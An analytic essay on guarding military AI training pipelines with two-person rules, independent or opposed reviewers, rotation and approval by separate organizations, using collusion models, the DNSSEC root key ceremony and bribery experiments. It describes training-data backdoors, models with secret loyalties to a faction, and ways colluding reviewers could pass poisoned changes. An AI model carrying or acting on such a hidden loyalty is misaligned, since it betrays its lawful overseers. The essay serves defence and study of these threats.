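# Choosing Independent Reviewers for Military AI Training: Random Assignment, Rotation and Approval by Separate Organizations

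## The two-person rule in model training and how it can fail

A two-person rule lets an action go ahead only if two authorized people approve it or carry it out together. Armed forces have applied such rules to nuclear weapons for decades. Security researchers now propose something similar for training AI models, so that no single engineer, officer or executive can quietly alter a model that a military will later depend on. The rule protects against one person acting alone, but much less against two people who want the same thing, have traded favours, or answer to the same commander. Organizations can strengthen it by choosing reviewers at random, moving them to other posts after a set time, or taking them from services, agencies and branches of government that do not answer to one another. All of these measures take up honest people's time, and some also reduce the expertise available.

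### From training data to every deployed copy

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Engineers shape these numbers through training, rather than writing out the model's behaviour line by line as programmers do for ordinary software. The training pipeline is the set of steps that make or alter the model: choosing the data, writing the training code, setting the objectives (what counts as a good answer), running the training, testing and release. In the first and largest stage, pre-training, the model learns from trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words), much of it public text. Post-training then uses much smaller sets of example answers and human ratings. It determines most of what a user notices, such as the model's tone, what it refuses and whose instructions it puts first when two people give conflicting ones.

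After release, a planning assistant at one headquarters and another at a base overseas may run exact copies of the same weights, so any change someone made to the weights before release will be in both. That is the main reason to guard the training pipeline more closely than any one machine. Someone who alters the model before release only has to do it once, while an officer who wants to draw a brigade into wrongdoing has to win people over one by one, and some of them will talk.

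In *AI Integrity*, a survey of ways to corrupt AI models and defend against them, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point mostly to training data as the way an allegiance could get into a model. An outsider can plant material in public text but can't control whether it survives filtering. An insider can reach the post-training sets, which come mostly from private sources and which, they suspect, companies vet less carefully. An attacker may need very little data. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 documents were enough to give models of up to 13 billion parameters a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue sets off. Someone could also swap the approved file for a different one, but the checksum (a short code computed from the file's contents) would no longer match.

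A reviewer has a fair chance of recognizing hostile code, but poisoned training data is harder to catch because the examples may look normal. Banerjee and Aarne describe a published attack that got past an automated judge even after researchers had told it exactly what to look for. A second reviewer therefore probably protects a training change less than a second person protects a bomb, even if nobody colludes.

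### Who builds and approves American military models

Private companies build the frontier models that the Pentagon uses. In May 2026, the department announced agreements to bring AI to its classified networks with OpenAI, Oracle, Amazon Web Services, SpaceX, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection and Microsoft (Edwards, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*, 2026). Anthropic is not among them. The Pentagon has designated it a supply chain risk, and the company is fighting that decision in court. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported both the planned migration and the first deployments of frontier models tuned for military use.

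The Pentagon runs GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work that offers military or government versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. Before models are added to it, they go through security tests involving the Defense Information Systems Agency and the National Security Agency, according to a former official cited in Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). Both agencies are part of the Defense Department. The department develops its combat AI separately, on classified networks.

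On November 13, 2026, the Pentagon renamed its lead AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the Super Intelligence Office, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The office appears to be short of reviewers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, found that the office's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring, according to The Vanguard USA's *GAO* (2026), which cites Defense News. The under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, has ordered a study of, among other things, a common security authorization that several military departments would accept, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified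 Networks*. Vendors would no longer have to repeat the same tests, but fewer separate organizations might then examine any given model.

These approvals mostly concern a finished product. Changes to data and code happen earlier, inside the suppliers, so a two-person rule would have to apply mainly there.

### What the rule requires, and its cousin from accounting

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) is meant to prevent a "lone individual" from performing an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure on a nuclear weapon, a nuclear weapon system or a certified critical component. The Air Force marks out no-lone zones, where at least two authorized people must be present during any task.

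People who borrow the two-person rule tend to forget how much it requires of the second person. U.S. Air Force safety rules require that both people be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized procedure in the task, so a signature from someone who cannot follow the change does not count. An earlier Department of Defense directive, replaced in December 2024, also barred people with Sigma 14 access from two-person teams that might gain access to a weapon. Sigma 14 is an Energy Department category for information about how someone might defeat a weapon's safeguards. There is an exception for emergencies that immediately threaten people's safety or a weapon's security, but the 2013 instruction specifies that war plan exercises are not emergencies. A training pipeline would need an exception at least as narrow, since a person looking for a shortcut would claim urgency.

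Separation of duties comes from bookkeeping. The clerk who approves a payment does not also write the cheque and keep the ledger, so stealing money and hiding the theft takes more than one person. The two-person rule puts two people on one step, while separation of duties gives different steps to different people, and the two are easy to combine. Banerjee and Aarne want several people to authorize any change to a dataset or its filters, and to authorize the model before release, with an independent check that the released model is the one they approved. They would also split the filters among teams so that no insider understands the whole pipeline, though they admit this slows the work and concentrates power in the few who do understand it.

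### Factions and what they might want from a model

Here, a faction is a group inside the armed forces, government or a supplier that acts together for its own ends against the lawful chain of authority. Factional capture means that such a group has gained the power to make the changes it wants to a model despite the approval rules. The two-person rule is better suited to stopping a lone spy than to preventing factional capture.

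The fullest argument that factions would want this is *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organization Forethought in April 2025. It names the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters. It starts from the point that seizing power has always required soldiers to take part and officials to keep working afterwards, so their reluctance is a check on coups. The check is limited, since a small force can be enough if everyone else stays in barracks (ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana), but a plotter still has to recruit that force. AI systems that replace soldiers and officials would remove the need for their cooperation.

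Forethought distinguishes two ways in which a model might serve a plotter. With a singular loyalty, developers openly build the system to obey one person or a small group. In one Forethought scenario, a military under time pressure buys robots that will follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody has settled which comes first. A system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its institution while advancing someone else's interests, and it may plant the same loyalty in the models it helps to build. A secret loyalty can pass review only if the reviewers miss it or are complicit, whereas a singular loyalty can be approved openly as a policy their boss favours.

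All of this rests on arguments and hypothetical scenarios. Forethought writes that its risk factors depend on AI far more capable than that of April 2025. It judged at the time that training a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult because of the technical work involved, but it expected this obstacle to shrink as AI systems took over AI research and fewer people watched. There is reason to guard the training pipeline even without robot armies. In another of the scenarios, officers hack an AI advice system so that it tells everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has all but succeeded. A faction that could train the model to give this advice would not need to hack the system.

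Many of Forethought's recommendations would let more people block or inspect the work. Orders to military AI systems should pass through several officials in the hierarchy or need approval from several senior ones, possibly with a judicial veto. Militaries should develop their systems with AI from more than one provider. Outside auditors should see the model's internals, the training data, the code and the history of changes to it. Legislators from all the major parties, as well as the executive, should get information about capabilities and safeguards. One team should write the specification of how the model ought to behave, another should turn it into training data, and a third should run the training. Models could refuse to help with the most sensitive research until several people approve it, and projects that use a lot of computing power could need even more approvals.

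Forethought grants that a leader strong enough to attempt a coup could be strong enough to remove these protections first. But it argues that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's contract terms by itself, that people who would lose influence will resist, and that many would-be plotters are opportunists who would never start without an easy opening. The last point seems the strongest argument for a two-person rule, which can be worth having even if a determined conspiracy would beat it. Forethought concedes in a footnote that such a conspiracy might consist of only two people, one to write the code for a secret loyalty and the other to approve it.

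### Collusion by deal, by shared aim and by order

Collusion by deal is an exchange of favours. Say an engineer at a supplier wants to add training examples that make a logistics model recommend the supplier's own maintenance contracts. A colleague approves them, and the following week the engineer approves the colleague's overdue change without reading it. Neither cares what the other's change is for, as long as the other keeps the bargain.

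Two reviewers who share an aim can defeat the rule without making a deal. Suppose both belong to a group of officers who believe that the civilian government is about to give away the country's security. One proposes data that teaches a planning model to treat a certain commander's word as final. The other understands what the data does and gladly approves it, without being paid and perhaps without the two ever having discussed it.

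Two reviewers may collude because a superior orders them to, even if neither stands to gain or believes in the change. Suppose the director of a programme tells both reviewers that the change has to be in by Friday and that the lawyers are content. Both have doubts, but they sign because the director writes their appraisals. Banerjee and Aarne observe that senior leaders, by which they mean company executives, can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and put pressure on internal reviews. The pressure is worse in an armed force, because subordinates are ordinarily required to obey, and one who refuses risks punishment unless the order was in fact unlawful.

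In all these cases the approval log contains the same two names and two times, as it would if an honest but tired second reviewer had approved the change without reading it. A real faction would probably mix its methods, with a committed core, some subordinates who follow orders and perhaps one or two paid outsiders. A safeguard that undermines deals but has no effect on shared aims or orders may therefore only change how the faction gets its second signature.

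Nobody appears to have published figures on how often reviewers of AI models collude, or a trial of random assignment, rotation or outside approvers in a military training pipeline. The evidence has to come from auditing, customs, peer review, laboratory bribery games, weapons custody and the study of coups. It is stronger on deals between reviewers than on shared aims or orders, because researchers on audits, customs and bribery mostly study people who collude for money or favours. Shared aims and orders matter more in barracks and ministries, where researchers can rarely run experiments.

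## What makes two reviewers independent

A reviewer is compromised if someone has corrupted, recruited or ordered them to approve a change that they ought to refuse. Two reviewers are independent if the chance that one is compromised is the same whether or not the other is. Independence is separate from honesty, so two dishonest reviewers with no connection to each other can be independent. Two scrupulous officers with the same commander may not be, because that commander could order both to approve the change.

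The definition only works with a particular threat in mind. Suppose an Army officer and a Navy officer both review a change to a planning model. A clique inside the Army could recruit the Army officer or get his colonel to pressure him, but it would have no special influence over the Navy officer. The two are therefore independent, or close to it, against that clique. But the defence minister can give orders to both officers and end both careers, so the second signature adds very little protection against the minister. Anyone who describes reviewers as independent should therefore specify whose influence they are independent of.

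### How much correlation costs

Suppose each reviewer has the same chance, p, of being compromised. If the two are independent, the chance that both are compromised is p times p. The correlation between them, written ρ (the Greek letter rho), measures how far they tend to go wrong together. It is 0 if they have no connection and 1 if they are always compromised together or not at all. The chance that both are compromised is then

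p² + ρp(1 − p)

The formula is a rearrangement of the definition of correlation. For two events that each have chance p, ρ = (P(both) − p²) / (p(1 − p)), where P(both) is the chance that both happen.

If each reviewer has a 5% chance (p) of being compromised and there is no correlation (ρ) between them, both are compromised 0.25% of the time, or in one pair out of 400. If ρ is 0.3, both are compromised about 1.7% of the time, or in one pair out of 60, which is nearly seven times as often. This is because the correlation raises the chance that the second reviewer is compromised when the first is, from one in twenty to about one in three.

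| Correlation (ρ) | Both compromised if p = 5% | Both compromised if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 0.05 | 0.49% | 0.06% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 0.31% |
| 1 | 5% | 1% |

Even a correlation of 0.05, which would be hard to notice in practice, almost doubles the risk at p = 5%. Correlation also reduces the benefit of more careful vetting. Cutting p from 5% to 1% makes an independent pair 25 times safer, but makes a pair with a correlation of 0.3 only five to six times safer.

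These values of p and ρ are only illustrations, but a small shared risk can produce a correlation of that size. Suppose each of two reviewers has a 5% chance of going bad on their own, and there is a 2% chance that their shared commander has joined a faction and orders both to sign, which they do. The chance of two bad signatures is then about 2.2%, and the correlation is 0.28. A third reviewer under the same commander lowers the risk only to 2.0%, because the commander can order three people about as easily as two.

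The relevant p is the chance that a reviewer is compromised given that someone is trying to poison the training data. This is likely to be higher than the share of disloyal people in the armed forces as a whole, because by the time poisoned data reaches the reviewers, a faction already exists and has probably been looking for allies in the review office.

### What ties reviewers together

The easiest tie to find is the common superior, the lowest person or office that can give both reviewers orders or affect their careers. For two engineers on one team, it is the team leader. For a reviewer from the Defense Information Systems Agency and another from the National Security Agency, it is somewhere near the top of the Defense Department. Two reviewers are generally more independent when their common superior is more senior. Few people hold such senior posts, and their orders usually have to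 pass through two separate chains of command, where more people might object to them or talk about them. This seniority doesn't help if the common superior is the threat. Any two reviewers inside the executive branch are ultimately under the president, who can remove most of the senior officials in between.

Two reviewers are less independent if they share an employer, since it pays them both and can dismiss them. Reviewers from rival suppliers may still share a customer. If the Pentagon buys from both companies, an official who controls the contracts has some power over both reviewers, even if he has never given either of them an order.

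Patronage is harder to see because it may not appear on any organization chart. A general who promoted both reviewers years ago may now have no authority over either, but each may still feel indebted to him or hope for his help again. Whether the reviewers are independent therefore depends on who wrote their earlier appraisals and who will decide their next posts, as well as who commands them today.

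Officers from the same unit or academy class know whom they can trust, even after they are posted to different places. In South Korea, a secret society of officers called Hanahoe formed around one class of the military academy. Its members were central to the coup of December 1979, in which Chun Doo-hwan's men arrested the army chief of staff. Many of them would have appeared on paper to be independent reviewers because they served in separate commands.

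Shared ideology is probably the worst tie between reviewers for designers of a review system. It leaves no record and can link reviewers who have never met. It can also strengthen suddenly. A disputed election or a lost war may push many officers to the same side within a week, so a correlation estimated in quiet years could be badly wrong during the crisis in which a faction would act. Asking reviewers about their politics is an unattractive solution because a faction could use their answers as a recruiting list.

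### Seven people and the internet's root key

The people who guard the internet's root key have quantified the risk of collusion. The domain name system turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures that let a computer check that nobody has forged the answer, and all of these signatures trace back to one key at the root. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, keeps the key in tamper-resistant hardware at two secure sites. Its staff and a group of outside volunteers meet at set times to use it in a scripted ceremony.

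*DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020), from IANA, the part of ICANN that runs the root, requires at least seven people to activate the root zone's key-signing key. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness enter the safe room together, and two safe controllers each open a different safe. Three of seven crypto officers then use their own keys to reach the smartcards that switch the hardware on. IANA estimates that the chance of finding a group of colluders in any of the required combinations is below one in a million, assuming that 5% of the trusted people are dishonest.

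IANA calls this a binomial probability, which means the figure assumes that each person is equally likely to be dishonest, independently of the others. IANA gives no working beside the figure, but the calculation is easy to redo. Two people hold each of the four staff roles at a site (Schlyter, Ljunggren and Lamb, 2010, *Root Zone DNSSEC KSK Ceremonies Guide*). At a dishonesty rate of 5%, the chance that at least one of the two people in a role is dishonest is 9.75%, and the chance that this happens in all four roles is about one in 11,000. The chance that at least three of the seven crypto officers are dishonest is 0.38%. Multiplying the last two probabilities gives roughly one in 2.9 million, well within IANA's limit.

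However, Schlyter and colleagues also specify that ICANN's own staff fill all four of those roles. Suppose that either all of these staff join a conspiracy or none do, because somebody with power over ICANN can win them all over at once, and that the chance of them all joining is again 5%. The chance of a successful conspiracy is then about one in 5,300, more than 500 times the figure for independent staff, even though the number of people and the honesty of each are unchanged.

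ICANN seems to recognize the problem. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires that the crypto officers come from "organizationally separate parties" with no affiliation to ICANN, to its affiliate PTI, which operates the key, or to Verisign, which maintains the root zone. The same policy prints the PIN for every smartcard, 11223344, so the protection clearly comes from the people and the locked boxes. The officers were also unpaid volunteers, and ICANN asked in its *Review of Trusted Community Representation in Root Zone DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* (2014) whether even covering their expenses would make them less independent of ICANN. Volunteers who pay for their own travel to ceremonies owe ICANN nothing, but presumably fewer people can afford to do it.

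The list of forbidden affiliations has changed along with the threat. In 2010, ICANN's *Launch TCR Selection* also barred anyone affiliated with the U.S. Department of Commerce. The U.S. government still authorized changes to the root at the time, and CircleID's *DNSSEC Root Signature, Almost There!*, a commentary from that year, described ICANN and Verisign as the government's partners in running it. For anyone worried about interference by the U.S. government, the two organizations therefore had a common superior. The current rule, in IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, omits the department, probably because by 2020 Verisign did this work under a contract with ICANN.

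The 5% figure is hard to check against experience. By January 2014, after 14 ceremonies, ICANN had not removed any of its 21 volunteers for lack of integrity. At a rate of 5%, about one of the 21 would be dishonest on average, but there would be a one-in-three chance that none were, and a dishonest volunteer might go unnoticed. The record contains even less evidence about whether dishonest people would turn up singly or in groups.

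The calculation also covers only conspirators who follow the procedure. A key holder who took part in the 23rd ceremony explained on the Internet Society website in 2015 that in an emergency ICANN's staff could drill open the deposit boxes and use the smartcards themselves. The outside officers would find the damage at the next ceremony, when they inspect the boxes and tamper-evident bags, so they are better able to detect misuse by ICANN's staff than to prevent it. Reviewers of a training pipeline could easily be in the same position if an administrator of the computing cluster can start a training run without going through the approval system. They would then need a way to compare what ran with what they had approved.

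### Two reviewers with the same AI tool

Training datasets are too large for anyone to read in full, so reviewers will probably use AI models to screen them. If both reviewers rely on the same model, they share its blind spots, and an author who finds examples that the model misses can get past both reviewers without bribing or persuading either. The formula applies to honest mistakes as well as to disloyalty, with p as the chance that a reviewer misses a bad change.

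The best evidence suggests that giving reviewers tools from different companies would help, but less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, where 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, pairs of models agreed on the wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked among the three wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the average was 42%, against 13% for random choices.

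Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did models with the same architecture. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed. On the smaller leaderboard, sharing a company was associated with about 2 percentage points more agreement, while a rise of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with more than 5 points. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company mattered more. Kim and colleagues also found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, though they knew of no publicly stated link between the two. Using review tools from different companies is therefore little guarantee that their errors will differ, and choosing the best tool for each reviewer may make the reviewers' errors more similar.

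The same work includes a test closer to reviewing. When one model graded the answers of others, it overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It marked wrong answers as right because it would have made the same mistakes. This is a problem for a pipeline in which one model writes the training examples and a closely related model checks them.

Exam questions are very different from poisoned training data, which somebody has designed to look normal. The 60% also measures how alike the models' errors are when both err, so it is not a value of ρ. A review office needs to know how often both tools miss the same bad change, which it can measure by planting known bad examples in a dataset and counting the misses. If each tool misses 10% of them and both miss the same 4%, the correlation is about 0.33, and the pair lets through four times as many as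 independent tools would. The office cannot test the loyalty of human reviewers this way. A simpler precaution against shared tool errors is to have one reviewer read a random sample of the data before seeing any tool's results.

### Independent reviewers and opposed ones

Two reviewers can have opposed interests without being independent. Many American election offices have ballots handled by teams of one Democrat and one Republican. The two may well be neighbours who have worked at the same polling place for twenty years under the same county official, which would hardly make them independent by the tests above. The arrangement works because a fraud that helps one party hurts the other, so at least one of them has a reason to watch for it and object.

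In the formula, opposed interests make ρ negative. If p is 5%, ρ can fall to about −0.05, where the chance that both reviewers are compromised is zero. Opposed reviewers are therefore safer than independent ones against threats on which their interests conflict. They are also likely to check more carefully, because an opponent of a change wants to find something wrong with it, while an independent reviewer with no stake in it may approve it just to finish work.

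But two opponents check each other only on matters where their interests conflict. If a developer wants to rig a local referendum on a casino and neither party has taken a side, he can bribe both members of the team, and party loyalty gives neither of them a reason to object. Opponents may also have the same superior. Two colonels competing for one promotion are rivals, but if the general who decides on it wants a change approved, each has an extra reason to sign before the other does.

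Finding an opponent for each kind of training change is harder than finding a Democrat and a Republican. If a logistics model might steer maintenance contracts to its own supplier, an engineer from a competing supplier would be an excellent reviewer, though the first company would probably object to giving a competitor access to its training data. If a planning model might treat one commander's word as final, the natural opponent is someone from an office whose consent that commander would otherwise need. Reviewers from two services may fight over budgets and still agree that the armed forces should have more say and civilians less. A review system that relies on opposed interests has to be designed around particular frauds, and will be weak against those nobody anticipated. Independent reviewers are less effective against any single fraud, but choosing them depends less on guessing what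 a faction will want.

### A review body with one appointer

One proposed framework for AI companies with military, intelligence and police customers would set up a seven-person Defense AI Review Body inside the company. The body would review contracts and advise whether they meet the company's standards on human control over the use of force and on mass profiling, but it would have no role in approving training changes. The company's leaders could go ahead with a contract against the body's advice, but a yearly report to the AI staff would include how many times they had done so. At least four members would come from AI research, two from the teams that serve public-sector customers, and one from outside AI research and engineering, perhaps a lawyer. All seven would report to the company's Chief Scientist, who would also appoint them.

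This design is reasonable protection against a sales division that badly wants a contract. Five of the seven members have no career stake in defence revenue, and the other two must stand aside when their own team's deals come up. If each member independently had a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that a majority would be compromised is about one in 5,000.

Most of that protection disappears if the Chief Scientist is compromised, because the Chief Scientist chooses the members and is the only person who can remove them before their terms end. If there is a 2% chance that a faction controls the Chief Scientist, and the members follow, then the chance of a compromised majority is also about 2%, roughly a hundred times what it would be if the members were independent. Drawing members from several divisions doesn't change this, because the same person appointed them all. If the Chief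 Scientist leaves, the chair, whom the Chief Scientist picked, takes over the power to appoint members.

The framework's rules should make it riskier to punish a member for an unwelcome finding. The Chief Scientist would have to explain any removal in writing to the other members, and managers could not count a member's findings against them in pay or promotion. Members who resign over the handling of a finding could tell the AI staff about the disagreement in general terms. The rules do much less to stop a Chief Scientist from appointing agreeable people. Such members would make few adverse findings to override, so the yearly report would show no overrides and look reassuring.

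Secrecy further reduces the number of independent judgements. Only two or three members would have top-secret clearance, so on a classified contract the others would have to rely on an unclassified summary from them, much as two reviewers might rely on one AI tool. The body could ask another cleared person, possibly from outside the company, for a second summary, but only if a majority had doubts about the first.

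The simplest fix would be to let someone other than the Chief Scientist appoint some of the members. Under the framework, any two members can open a review of an active contract at any time. If the company's board appointed one member and an outside organization appointed another, and the Chief Scientist could remove neither, those two could open a review that the Chief Scientist didn't want. They would still need two more votes to sustain a finding.

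## How colluding reviewers find, trust and hold each other to a deal

Two reviewers with different employers and no common superior can still make a deal. First they have to find each other, which is risky because an honest colleague may report whoever asks. Then each has to trust the other to keep the promise, since no court will enforce it. Gneezy (2016), in *Bribery Greed versus reciprocity*, points out that economic models that assume people are selfish can explain a bribe if the payment depends on the briber getting what he wanted, or if the two sides expect to deal with each other again. Reviewers who trade approvals are mostly in the second situation.

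### Buying a supervisor

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), the economist Jean Tirole described how a supervisor comes to side with the person he supervises. In his model, a principal wants some work done, an agent does it, and a supervisor watches the agent and reports to the principal. His examples include a defence department overseeing a contractor for the government, and a colonel reporting on his regiment to his superiors.

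In his example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. An engineer checks a sample and tells the firm how many faults he found, but the firm can't see the faults itself. If the firm can observe every payment between the worker and the engineer, it gets honest reports cheaply. It pays the engineer a flat salary, so he gains nothing by lying, and it cuts the worker's pay when the engineer reports faults.

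The flat salary stops working once the worker can pay the engineer in secret. Suppose a bad report would cost the worker $100. The engineer earns nothing extra for honesty, so even a $10 bribe to leave the faults out makes both of them better off. The firm could offer the engineer a bonus for reporting faults, but the worker would pay up to $100 to avoid the report. The bonus would therefore have to be more than $100 to prevent the deal, and it would also tempt the engineer to invent faults.

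In Tirole's extreme version, the firm sees only that the parts have arrived, so it gains nothing by hiring a supervisor. If the firm later sees something connected to quality, it does better because it can tie the supervisor's pay to that. A review office could similarly judge reviewers on how the model performs in later tests, but a backdoor that waits for a rare cue may not show up in any test while the reviewer still works there.

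Tirole expects colluders to secretly reward each other mostly with favours, because cash leaves evidence. Foremen who cover for their workers, for example, get a quieter workshop in return. Defence contractors hire civil servants they have dealt with, and can always say they wanted the official's talent. For reviewers, the obvious favour is another approval, which takes almost no effort and looks like ordinary work.

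The favour may also be to stop checking. In Tirole's model, an agent pays the supervisor to misreport what he found. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add deals in which the agent pays him to stop monitoring. In their model, the principal can ignore these added deals if supervision readily produces information. Reviewing training data doesn't readily produce information, because poisoned examples can look normal. A reviewer paid not to look can also truthfully say that he saw nothing wrong.

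Long relationships make such deals easier to enforce, which is why Tirole thinks organizations may want to keep relationships short. He adds that collusion can also happen higher up. In a conscript army, the soldiers leave after their service while the officers deal with each other for years, so the officers may collude against the soldiers. Similarly, a reviewer and a director who have worked together for a decade could collude against a data engineer on a six-month contract who objects to a training change.

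### A deal between strangers in four stages

Computer science conferences provide a close parallel to reviewers trading approvals, because the people who review papers usually submit papers too. Reviewers bid for the papers they would like to review, and software assigns them partly on that basis. Some now advertise on public social platforms for strangers who will bid for their paper and give it a high score in return for the same favour. Xing and Brian (2026), in *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, model such a deal as a game with four stages:

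1. Recruitment. A reviewer posts an invitation. The conference may see it and punish him, and the person who answers may be collecting evidence.
2. Exchange. Each needs to know which paper to bid for, so one has to send a submission number first. That message gives the other person proof of the plot.
3. Bidding. Each promises to bid for the other's paper. Only the conference can see the bids, so a partner who doesn't get the paper may have been unlucky or may never have bid.
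4. Review. A partner who gets the paper writes either an inflated review or an honest one.

The last stage determines the others. Suppose a favourable review is worth 10 to its recipient, and writing one costs 2, counting the effort and the risk of punishment. If reviewers A and B each have the other's paper, A's payoffs are:

| | B inflates | B is honest |
|---|---|---|
| A inflates | 8 | −2 |
| A is honest | 10 | 0 |

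A is better off by 2 if he writes an honest review, whatever B does, because A's review can't change what B writes about his paper. This is true even if a favourable review is worth 1,000. Both would do better by keeping the bargain than by both being honest, but each does better still by breaking it while the other keeps it, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

The earlier steps of the deal then fail too, from last to first. If B won't return the favour, A wastes a bid by bidding for B's paper. If neither will bid, sending a submission number only creates evidence, and if nobody will send a number, there is no point in posting the invitation. Xing and Brian prove that this happens in a single round however large the benefit is. But people do post invitations, so something must punish partners who cheat.

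### What makes the promise stick

Xing and Brian find that three things help colluding reviewers enforce a deal. Authors always see the reviews of their own papers, so they learn whether a partner who was assigned the paper kept the deal. Major conferences have deadlines two or three months apart, so reviewers soon have another chance to trade. And the recruitment groups last from one deadline to the next, so members can name anyone who breaks a deal.

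Let δ (delta) be how much a colluder values the next round compared with this one. It depends mainly on the chance that the partnership lasts that long. Suppose, for simplicity, that each partner always gets the other's paper and that bidding costs nothing. If both keep the bargain for ever, each earns 8 in every round, which is worth 8/(1 − δ) in total. A partner who cheats earns 10 once and nothing afterwards. Keeping the bargain is at least as good if

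8/(1 − δ) ≥ 10, which means δ ≥ 0.2

The threshold is the cost of the favour divided by its value, or 2/10. Xing and Brian's full version also allows for the bidding:

δ ≥ (dπ + e)/b + c/(ab)

Here b is the value of a favourable review, d is the chance that the conference detects an inflated review, π (pi) is the penalty, and e is the effort of writing the review. The second term covers the bid, where c is the loss from using up a bid and a is the chance that the bid gets the reviewer the paper.

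Reviewers in a training pipeline could probably meet this condition more easily than strangers at a conference. They may work together for years and trade approvals every week. The approval log shows each of them whether the other has signed. Signing also takes seconds, while writing a convincing false review takes hours. In Xing and Brian's simulated population, 68% could sustain collusion when an inflated review took effort worth 40% of its benefit, and 92% could when a language model cut the effort to 8%. The exact percentages depend on how much the simulated people differ, but lowering the effort never reduced collusion in the settings tested.

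Detection deters collusion only above a threshold. Xing and Brian assume a penalty five times the value of a favourable review. In theory, the deal collapses once the conference catches more than about 11% of inflated reviews; in their simulation, this happened at about 8%. Raising the detection rate from 1% to 2% will catch a few more people but won't make the deal unprofitable.

The model also explains why someone would send evidence to a stranger. Let W be the value of a lasting partnership and L the loss from being reported. The first person should reveal his paper only if the chance that the other is genuine is at least L/(W + L), which is 57% with Xing and Brian's default settings. Exposure on a classified programme could mean prison, so L may be much larger. If L is 20 times W, the threshold rises to 95%. Severe penalties should therefore discourage approaches to strangers, but an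 officer may well be 95% sure of someone he has known since the academy.

In the model, the person he approaches gains W by joining and some reward by reporting him, so that person reports only if the reward is larger than W. Xing and Brian mention that a conference could plant false partners to make recruitment riskier, but they don't recommend it, partly because the conference would be deceiving its own volunteers, an objection that would presumably matter less to military counterintelligence.

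### What the simulated conference lost

No conference publishes its bids and assignments, so Xing and Brian simulated one with 6,000 papers, 9,000 reviewers and three reviews per paper. A simple two-person deal raised a participant's chance of acceptance from 25.0% to 28.2%. The gain was modest because colluders often weren't assigned their partner's paper despite bidding on it, and those who were wrote only one of its three reviews. Under a two-person rule, the second signer decides whether a change goes ahead, so a deal would be far more valuable.

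Xing and Brian then tried four kinds of detector on conferences where 5% of the reviewers were colluding. They set each detector to flag no more than 5% of honest reviewers and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged reviewers who are colluders with the share of colluders who are flagged. A perfect detector scores 1, and none of these scored above 0.322. The detector with that score found 23% of the colluders, and 53% of the reviewers it flagged were colluding. With the limit raised to 10% of honest reviewers, the best score against simple pairs rose to 0.567, but the best score against the most careful colluders stayed below 0.23.

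The damage didn't show up in the overall results either. Colluders using the most elaborate strategy pushed 70 honest papers out of the conference, but the average quality of accepted papers fell by only 0.002 standard deviations, because the papers that replaced them were almost as good. A poisoned training change might be just as hard to see in a model's average test scores, though it could do much more harm than a slightly worse paper. Of the defences they tested, Xing and Brian favour capped random assignment, partly because it prevents colluders from telling whether a partner cheated or was just unlucky.

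All these results are about simulated people who calculate their interests correctly. The invitations are real, but Xing and Brian had no data on how many led to inflated reviews.

### Whether a second official reduces bribery

Businesses and governments often call the two-person rule the four-eyes principle. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it with 192 participants in Munich. One player, the briber, could send up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled before it reached an official. An official who accepted the money could then do the briber a favour. The favour cost the official 4 units, gave the briber 16 and took 24 from either other participants in the session or a donation to Doctors without Borders. The same people played together for ten rounds.

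In some groups, two officials decided together. Each first chose privately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they couldn't agree after that, the honest option took effect, so either official could block the favour by refusing to agree to it.

The briber got the favour from a single official 25% of the time. With two officials, he got it 47% of the time when each received the full bribe, and 42% when they had to split it. If the two had decided independently, each agreeing 25% of the time, he would have got it about 6% of the time.

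When the two officials disagreed at first, the one who wanted to help the briber tended to win, and they returned the favour 73% of the time with full bribes and 53% with split ones. Schikora also sorted the 132 statements in their messages. In 56%, officials argued for earning more over time, mostly by returning the favour so that the bribes would keep coming. They mentioned the harm to others in only 12%. Pairs were also shrewder than single officials, returning the favour more often for large bribes and apparently less often for small ones.

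This is good evidence that a veto can fail when the people who hold it can talk to each other, but much weaker evidence of how often one would fail among officers. The experiment had only 28 pairs of officials, participants earned about €14 on average, and the instructions did not mention bribery. Nobody could actually get caught, because the 4-unit cost represented that risk.

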